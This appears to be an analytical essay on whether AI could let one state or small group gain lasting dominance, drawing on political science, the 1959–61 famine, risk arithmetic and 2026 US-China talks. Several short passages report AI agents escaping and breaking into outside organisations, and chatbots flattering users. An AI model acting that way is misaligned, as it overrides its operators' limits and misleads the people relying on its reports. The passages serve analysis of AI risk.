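Other writers expect one state to get so far ahead that its rivals can't stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters argue that automated research would turn a small lead in AI into an insurmountable one. The leader could then design weapons that let it disarm its opponents with little loss to itself, and forcibly shut down every other AI programme.

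Disarming a nuclear power would be extremely hard. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" to mean a lead so large that rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. They distinguish it from a smaller lead, which would let a state subdue others but leave that protection in place. To gain a monopoly, a state would need AI that could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down whatever missiles survived a first strike. If a rival could still fire 300 warheads and the defence stopped each with 99% probability, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would require the defence to stop each warhead more than 99.98% of the time. The leading state would also have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a real attack.

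Amadori and colleagues report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests avoiding this attack by offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept limits on its AI, and in return the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. But Fearon says a rising state can't make this kind of promise credible. If Chinese leaders expected such an offer, they would have a reason to act before the United States could make it. The United States could make the deal more believable by giving China something that would be hard to take back, such as a large stock of advanced chips on Chinese soil, though this would reduce the lead that made the deal possible.

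### Dominance through growth

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the country leading in AI could end up producing almost all the world's output. If AI and robots can build more AI and robots, that country's economy might grow faster as it gets larger, which would keep widening its early lead.

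Much depends on whether other countries join in, as simple arithmetic shows. The table starts with a country that produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after one year | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3% a year | 26.3% | 87 years |
| Doubles every year | 3% a year | 39% | 9 years |
| Doubles every year | 3% in the first year, then doubles every year | 39% | never |

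In the last case, the leader gets a one-year start and then its share stops rising. Outsiders have recently been only months behind in AI on public measures. A leader would therefore have to keep its methods secret or withhold chips and robots, unless growth accelerated so sharply that a few months' start was enough. Trade would also help the others catch up, because they could buy the machines that made the leader rich.

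The leader might also run out of energy. If American energy use doubled along with output, after about nine doublings it would equal all the sunlight that falls on the country. The United States would then have to find energy in space or make deals with other states, which own most of the world's land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts races to grab resources in space for similar reasons.

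Growth this fast wouldn't avoid the commitment problem. Suppose, very crudely, that a country's chance of winning a war against the rest equals its share of world output. With the numbers used earlier, the others would attack if the leader's share rose from 25% to more than 26.6% in a year. Growth of 10% a year stays just below that limit, so the leader could outgrow the world peacefully, but this would take nearly a century. Doubling every year would far exceed the limit and give rivals a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader in the first year. However, they would have to act together, and each might wait for the others to take the risk.

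### Whether others resist a single superpower

Political scientists have argued about a similar question since the Soviet collapse left the United States as the only superpower. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for other states to counter by arming or forming alliances. He argued that any state that armed heavily enough to challenge Washington would alarm its neighbours first, and they would try to contain it. He also expected peace among the great powers, since none of them could hope to replace the leader.

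The size of the lead determines whether an alliance against the leader could work. If the leader has 40% of the world's military power and three rivals have 20% each, the three together are stronger. If the leader has 70%, even an alliance of everyone else would lose, and joining one would only attract punishment.

Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that dominance by one state still produces wars, mostly against smaller countries. When there were two superpowers, a small state that quarrelled with one could ask the other for protection. With only one superpower, the small state has to protect itself, often by seeking nuclear weapons, which gives the superpower a reason to attack before the small state gets them. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War.

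These arguments are more compatible than they look. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were costly, but neither made another country the leading power, so Monteiro's evidence doesn't show that a dominant state will fall. The American lead shrank mainly because China grew, which it did without an alliance or a major war. A group that controlled advanced AI could therefore expect frequent small conflicts, but a rival catching up would threaten its rule more. Small states might also be harder to defeat than Iraq was if cheap, slightly outdated AI helped them attack power grids or build dangerous weapons.

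### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about the dangers of AI while continuing to compete over it. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the Chinese government, but the American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

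The US-China AI incident channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

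Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

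These talks matter mostly for the risk of escalation. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and damaged a Chinese power grid. Beijing might suspect sabotage, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. But an American saboteur could use the same explanation as a cover story, and Beijing couldn't check it. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither would learn from this what the other was training. The announced terms also set no limit on AI development that either side could enforce by sabotage, so the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe isn't yet an agreed policy.

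American officials talk more like supporters of dominance. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own advantage. China has little reason to accept that arrangement permanently.

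The American lead isn't large enough to discourage resistance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, a kind of balancing that Wohlforth would expect only if rivals could catch up with the leader.

Under Fearon's inequality, China also has no strong reason to attack now, because public measurements of AI models show little sign of a sudden shift in power. Chinese leaders might attack if they came to believe, even wrongly, that automated research was about to give the United States a decisive lead.

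Goodwill between Trump and Xi can't remove this danger. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports new disputes over Chinese regulations ahead of a meeting planned for 14 and 15 December in Miami. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But Trump has about two years left in office and can't make promises for his successor.

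## Mistakes by a small group compared with the dangers of wide access

Even without rivals, a small group in sole control of advanced AI could lose everything by making a large enough mistake. A company that misjudges its market loses customers to a competitor, and a government with a bad policy can look at a neighbour that does better, but this group would have nobody to compare itself with. Wide access to powerful AI is also dangerous, because one person among billions might use it to kill millions.

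### Knowledge that rulers lack

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could collect the knowledge it would need to run an economy well. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge that a vessel is about to leave half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. For example, a planner may know that a province has 1,000 lorries without knowing that 300 of them are cut off by a flooded river.

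Prices solve part of this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. Hayek thought planning would be much easier if nothing ever changed, because the hard part is adjusting to events that only people nearby have noticed.

People who do know something may also be afraid to tell a ruler. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter in a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe uses the example of Emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and entered musical contests. Nero could command applause, but he couldn't find out whether anyone liked the music. Wintrobe concludes that the more powerful a dictator is, the less he knows about his subjects and the more reason he has to be afraid.

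Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, tested that conclusion with a model. A ruler is popular with probability $p$. If he is popular, he always sees signs of public support. If he is unpopular, he still sees them with probability $q$, which rises with repression because frightened people pretend. Once he has seen support, the chance that he really is popular is

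$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 30%. In a mild regime where $q$ is 10%, a ruler who sees public support has an 81% chance of being popular. His opponents can see this too, so they leave him alone. In a harsh regime where $q$ is 90%, the chance is only 32%, so public support is almost no evidence that he is popular. He can call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or do nothing and risk his position.

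Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't always hold in this model, because a repressive state can also call out its forces more easily. A very repressive ruler calls them out whatever the crowd shouts, and survives. A moderately repressive ruler is more likely to gamble that the support is real. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu lost that gamble in December 1989. Party officials had assembled a crowd to cheer him, but it jeered, and he was executed four days later.

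A group with automated police could easily call out its security forces, so it could stay in power while knowing very little about the people it ruled. Its ignorance would be more likely to harm those people than to end its rule.

### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

The worst famine in history followed this pattern. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China in three years, almost all of them in the countryside, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Food production per person fell by about 15% in 1959, but Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that this drop alone could not have caused the famine. After the state took its share of that year's harvest, the villages still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 that the researchers estimate would have prevented mass death.

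Some villages must therefore have had far less than others. Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. They attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and demanded a larger share from more productive regions.

A simplified example shows how this could starve people in the places that grew the most grain. Suppose each person needs 100 units of grain to do heavy work and 43 to survive, and the harvest is 30% smaller than the government expected.

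| Units of grain per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 140 | 84 |
| Left after the fixed quota | 40 | 64 |
| Left if the state had taken the same share of the actual harvest | 70 | 70 |

With fixed quotas, people in the productive region starve, although the two regions together have enough food. If the quotas followed the harvest, everyone would live and the state would collect 84 units instead of 120.

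Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32% to 43% of the deaths. They call this a rough calculation, and it leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as moving farm workers into industry. But the finding that more productive regions had more deaths is well supported. Because officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, the researchers also estimated production from weather and land records, and they found the same pattern.

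Both Hayek's problem and Wintrobe's contributed. The government couldn't learn about each harvest quickly enough to change the quotas. Local officials also had reason to hide bad news. In the summer of 1959 Mao Zedong dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policies that were causing the shortage. The central government later blamed local leaders for reporting false harvests, which was partly true but also drew attention away from its own role.

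Villagers could do little to correct the mistake because the state had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped them from moving away. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims had already died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

The Party then ran campaigns to blame the weather and corrupt officials. Its survival, like that of North Korea's rulers in the 1990s, suggests that a mistake can kill millions without ending a group's control. A mistake ends that control only if it destroys something the group depends on or turns its members against one another.

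### Whether AI could supply the missing knowledge

AI could have prevented part of this disaster. Satellites can now estimate a harvest in advance, and an AI system could compare the estimate with warehouse records and change each quota the same day. If the researchers are right about the quotas, and if the government had wanted to save people, this could have saved up to two fifths of the victims.

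AI may also offer a way around Hayek's conclusion that planners had to leave many decisions to "the man on the spot", who knew the local circumstances. A controlling group could put a copy of its AI model in every location. Each copy would respond to local conditions while following the group's instructions, so the group could decentralise decisions without giving up any power. The group could also keep markets for ordinary goods, as China's leaders have done since they abandoned full central planning. Hayek's strong argument against central economic planning is therefore weaker as an argument against a small group holding political power.

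Wintrobe's problem is harder to solve with AI, because the data come from people who have reason to lie. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning could produce results that seem to confirm a ruler's own errors. Suppose the police train a system on past arrests to find dissidents. It directs them to the groups they already suspected, they arrest more people from those groups, and the new records seem to confirm the suspicion. In a democracy, the people arrested might protest, sue or vote, but an autocracy suppresses those corrections and may never discover the mistake.

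They also describe a case in which better technology didn't help. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities didn't use it. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting that there were no new cases until local political meetings had ended. A more intelligent system would have had the same problem, because the officials decided what went into it.

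The political scientist Eddie Yang found that AI does not let a government learn what people want while still silencing them, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). He tested this using 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive posts. The result is what one would expect, since a model can learn only from what people write, and people who fear punishment write less of what they think.

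Farrell and colleagues make a good case about opinions, but a weaker one about facts that a government can measure itself. Satellite data doesn't depend on reports from people who fear the ruler, and a sudden rise in orders for hospital oxygen can reveal an epidemic that officials are hiding. A ruler who understood the danger could also send inspectors to randomly chosen places and use their findings to correct the system. He would still struggle to learn what people thought of him. He could learn a great deal by reading their conversations with a chatbot they confided in, but only until they realised he was doing so.

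### Advisers that agree with the user

Accurate data are of little use to a leader whose AI adviser tells him what he wants to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher.

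Nonrival (2026), a newsletter that uses AI-written summaries, describes Stanford research on real conversations in which chatbots reinforced users' distorted beliefs. Some of those users lost relationships or careers. These users may have been unusually vulnerable, so the research is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would mislead a minister.

The formula for the dictator's dilemma also shows how flattery makes an adviser's approval less informative. Suppose half of a leader's plans are bad, and his AI adviser approves every good plan. If it also approves 20% of the bad ones, a plan it approves has an 83% chance of being good. If it approves 90% of the bad ones, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% he started with. Asking ten copies of the same model would not help much, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

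An AI adviser could, however, be more honest than a human one. It has no career or family to protect, and a group could train it to look for faults in every plan. But the leaders would choose the adviser, and Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering one. Bad advice is also becoming more dangerous, because AI has begun to influence how states decide whether to go to war, according to Erskine and Miller's *Computer says, “war”* (2026).

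### Many institutions, one model

A mistake spreads further when many institutions rely on the same system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failures may stop being isolated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no data, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose ten electricity companies each run their networks with a different AI model, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of a disabling fault. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in $10^{20}$. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the models are different, the other nine companies can nearly always help the one that fails.

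Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The owner of a shared system can correct a fault once for everybody, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians then had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Central rule can also make a single policy mistake harm everyone. If ten countries collect grain in different ways and one method causes a famine, the other nine can send food and avoid the same mistake. When one government imposes its method everywhere, nobody is left to help or to show that another method works better.

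### Losing control of one's own AI

A group could also keep everyone else away from its AI and still fail to control it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account this has four requirements:

1. The group can set goals and change them.
2. It can observe the world, decide what to do and act, and then repeat the process.
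3. It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of the systems and people working for it fit its own.

By this definition, China's government partly lost control of its food supply in 1959. It held all the formal power, but it learned about the harvest too late and acted even later. A controlling group could fail in the same way if it let AI gather its information, recommend its decisions and carry them out. If the AI's reports were wrong and nobody else could check them, the group would keep giving orders that no longer had the results it wanted, even if the AI never seized power.

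Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including break-ins at outside organisations, and both companies later paused some of their training or testing. The incidents are strong evidence that even the leading developers can't always keep their agents within limits. The pauses are more encouraging, because they show that a developer can still stop when it notices a problem. But the organisations the agents attacked were independent and free to complain in public, whereas people living under a group in sole control might be too frightened to report that its machines had harmed them.

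### The argument that wide access is worse

These are all reasons to expect a small group to make serious mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument for accepting that risk in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

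His argument has four steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually make mass destruction cheap and easy.
2. Among the millions of people who could then use it, a few will want to.
3. Police can't reliably stop them beforehand, and no world authority can make every country try.
4. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global government.

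He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that nobody should be confident that no such invention exists, though he doesn't claim to know that one does.

The argument's strength comes from large numbers. If $N$ people have the means and each uses them in a given year with an independent probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of at least one attack is

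$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Suppose each person with the means to cause a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using them. If 10,000 people have the means, the chance of an attack is 1% a year. If a million people have them, it is 63%. Now suppose a small group with exclusive control has a 2% chance each year of causing an equal disaster by mistake. That gives an even chance of disaster within 35 years, but it is still far safer than giving the means to a million people. Wide access would then be the unstable arrangement, because it would last only until the first attack, after which the survivors would probably demand that somebody take control.

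Defence could reverse this result. If vaccines, filters or software stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks, the yearly risk from a million people would fall from 63% to about 0.1%, well below the group's 2%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which varies by field. In cybersecurity, some developers give defenders their strongest models first, and defenders can fix a flaw once for everyone, though attackers can still strike before users install the fix. A biological attack is harder to repair because vaccines have to be physically made and delivered.

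The first step of the argument is also uncertain for AI. Instructions alone have seldom been enough to kill large numbers of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, and it produced the nerve gas sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, though it might have killed thousands. Practical difficulties like these offer some protection, which an AI system would weaken if it could guide people past them. But an attacker would still need materials and equipment, which governments can restrict without controlling AI.

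Even if all four steps hold, they don't justify exclusive control of AI. Governments restrict enriched uranium without controlling all physics research, and they could restrict AI help with making viruses while leaving translation and accounting available to everyone. This is harder with general AI, because one set of weights may contain both kinds of skill, and people who download an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards. That supports keeping some models closed, but it doesn't show that one group has to own them all.

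### Who watches the controllers

Bostrom imagines a system of preventive policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials respond to anything suspicious. The system could find someone building a bomb, but it could also find someone organizing a labor strike, and Bostrom acknowledges that it might help a tyrant. Permanent tyranny would be a disaster too, so a comparison with the dangers of wide access has to include the chance that the controllers are dangerous or become so.

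That chance may be far higher than one in a million, because people who want to dominate others have more reason to seek great power. The controllers could also do more harm than any outsider, because nobody would be strong enough to stop them. In the example above, with a 2% yearly chance of ruinous mistakes and a further 2% chance of tyranny, concentration would still be safer than wide access without good defences, but it would look much worse than wide access with them.

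Konwinski takes the risk of misuse seriously but argues that restricting research to a few companies makes AI less safe. He thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could openly challenge mistakes. This argument works well for accidents that people survive and study, but less well for Bostrom's black ball, since nobody can learn from a first mistake that kills most people. However, a small group can't learn from such a mistake either, and it has fewer people looking for warning signs.

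### What experts expect

Experts who study AI risks rate the two dangers about equally. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

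| Risk | No new measures | 95% interval | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The experts expected practical measures to reduce the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from centralised power by only about two fifths. One participant called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% included centralised power.

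These estimates are probably too high to use as forecasts of collapse. A catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. "Centralised power" included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than exclusive control. Many participants work on AI risk because it worries them, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but only for disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

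The survey also treated each risk separately. It didn't ask whether, or by how much, restricting access to prevent attacks would increase the danger from centralised power, so it can't show which arrangement is safer.

### Sharing control among several bodies

Some proposals try to keep dangerous AI away from most people without trusting any single group. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium*, propose an international organisation with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would govern it together and ban such work everywhere else. This would prevent a race, but every country would then depend on one laboratory, and its failures would affect them all.

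Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests an arrangement that the leading country might accept more easily. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium, in 1964 and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The United States began with a majority and later gave it up. This let it keep the lead in the early years while giving its partners a reason to join instead of building a rival system. The leader's control over an AI consortium would be harder to dilute, because a country that used its early majority to build superintelligence might no longer need partners.

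Konwinski proposes a research commons outside the leading companies, as a counterweight to them. Scientists from many institutions would share frontier models and large amounts of compute, and governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would be more useful for finding those companies' mistakes than for restraining them, since the companies could ignore its findings.

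Several bodies could also hold separate keys to one AI system, so that it would carry out major actions only if enough of them agreed. A version of this already protects the internet's address system, whose master key is stored at two sites. Seven people in different countries hold credentials for each site, and at least three of the seven have to attend before anyone can use the key there.

The number of keys required determines which kind of failure is more likely. Suppose five bodies each hold one key. In a given year, each body has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse the system, and a separate 10% chance of wrongly refusing an urgently needed action.

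| Keys required | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a needed action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys makes both failures about a tenth as likely as with a single controller. The benefit depends on the bodies being independent. Five ministries under one president would offer little protection. A court, an elected legislature and a foreign government would be harder to capture together, and they would also hear complaints that a small ruling group might not. But if all five bodies asked the same AI model whether to agree, one fault in the model could release every key at once.

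## Succession and the possibility of very long rule

Every member of a group that controls a powerful AI system will eventually retire or die. To last for centuries, the group has to keep replacing its members with people who want roughly what their predecessors wanted. Past autocracies have often replaced a dead leader, but several of the new leaders then changed course.

### How long autocracies have lasted

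*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as continuous while the same kind of group chooses the leaders and policies, so one regime can outlive several rulers. Iran's monarchy, for example, lasted through two shahs until clerics took over in 1979. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, lasted a median of eight years.

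Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. Even at a constant 2% a year, a regime has a 13% chance of lasting 100 years and about a one in 600 million chance of lasting 1,000.

More than half of the autocratic breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to a new autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. On one common measure, the median stretch of unbroken autocracy was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime. So when a controlling group loses power, a different group may take its place, and the excluded population may gain little.

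### What happens when a ruler dies

Death in office is less dangerous to a regime than most other ways of losing a leader. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) put the figure at about 80% for personalist dictatorships.

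Part of this difference comes from which rulers die in office. Those who did had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways, according to the political science site Good Authority. A ruler who lasts that long has usually removed his rivals, and his supporters have a lot to lose from a fight. A coup or an uprising, by contrast, is itself a sign that the regime is weak.

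An 87% chance of surviving each leader's death is still far too low for very long rule. If every leader ruled for 16 years and nothing else threatened the regime, it would have an even chance of failing by its fifth succession, after 80 years. Its chance of surviving all 62 successions in 1,000 years would be about one in 5,600.

Rulers make succession harder by refusing to plan for it. Good Authority reports that most autocrats avoid naming an heir because doing so gives ambitious officials somebody to support against the ruler. But if nobody knows who comes next, the ruler's supporters may start fighting over the position before he dies.

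A fixed succession rule can reduce both dangers. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that rivals deposed fewer monarchs where the eldest son inherited. Such an heir can wait, because he will usually outlive his father, and everyone at court knows whom to support. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that formal succession rules also protect modern dictators from coups.

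Ruling parties can stop a leader from choosing his son as successor. In seven modern cases where the ruler came before his party, five rulers groomed sons to succeed them, and all five sons took office. In 15 cases where the party came first, only three sons took office. An AI company's board might restrain a founder in a similar way, but only if he still needed the board.

### What the record can tell us about AI

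No regime that began after 1946 could have shown by 2010 that it could last 1,000 years. The average failure rates also combine fragile regimes with sturdy ones. In 1297 Venice largely closed its Great Council to new families, and the resulting elite ruled until Napoleon ended the republic 500 years later. At a constant 2% yearly risk of failure, only about one regime in 24,000 would last that long, yet the Ottoman dynasty and Korea's Joseon dynasty lasted longer. These cases are exceptional, but they suggest that the best-organised regimes can have a yearly risk well below 2%.

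All these regimes had mortal leaders and human staff, and nearly all had foreign rivals. A group that uses AI in 2026 still has all three, so the historical rates are a reasonable guide to its prospects. They may even overstate its chances of lasting, since a technology that changes every few months is probably harder to keep control of than land. They would be a much poorer guide if AI could replace the staff and the leaders.

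### Caplan on why totalitarian rule ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a regime that tried to control every part of life could last indefinitely. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people live more normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan says the important question is whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck.

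He thinks their main problem was a dilemma about successors. A totalitarian regime needs heirs who believe in it, so it would like to keep them away from foreign ideas. But it also has to keep up with richer and freer rivals, and future leaders can't learn from those rivals without seeing how well people live there. Party members who see this may lose faith, and one of them may eventually take over.

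This makes world government and life extension dangerous. A world government would leave no foreign country for the heirs to envy or keep up with, and nobody outside to defeat the regime in war. Life extension would let the original leader stay, so the regime would need no heirs. In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who want to unite the world against other catastrophes could bring about such a government.

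The history supports Caplan less clearly than it first appears to. Deng gave up much of Mao's programme, but the Communist Party still rules China, so a successor who relaxes a regime may help it survive. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and has kept his father's system, which counts against the idea that foreign influence softens heirs. Three or four regimes are very few to generalise from, but they suggest that a group's goals are harder to preserve than its power.

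### How AI could preserve a goal

Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution built from AGI in the strict sense could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years.

The institution first has to store its goal without losing any of it. It could do this by storing whole minds, such as AI systems that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted, or perhaps digital copies of the founders' brains, if that becomes possible. A written constitution can't preserve the whole goal, because its writers could not address inventions they had never imagined.

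Computers can preserve these minds almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting each bit to match the majority. If each of $n$ copies (an odd number) has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With 11 copies and a 1% error rate, the chance that most of the copies are wrong is about one in 2.3 billion. Repeating each part of a calculation on separate hardware can similarly correct errors made while the minds are running. The number of repetitions needed per step grows with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as many per step as a million-step one. A fire or an earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world.

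AI systems then have to carry out the goal. Human officials may betray a ruler for money, status or survival. Developers might be able to build AI without such motives, test it in thousands of simulated crises and inspect its reasoning. But nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would need to solve only a fairly easy version of this problem. The AI need not be smarter than people, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems.

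Even a well-aligned AI might drift, meaning that it changes as it learns about the world. To limit drift, the institution could restore an original copy whenever it faced an important decision. This copy would learn only what it needed to judge the case. Other original copies could hear the evidence in a different order, and if they reached different conclusions, the institution would know something was wrong. AI systems doing routine work could return to their original state every day. A system that needed years of experience would work under fresher copies, which could stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

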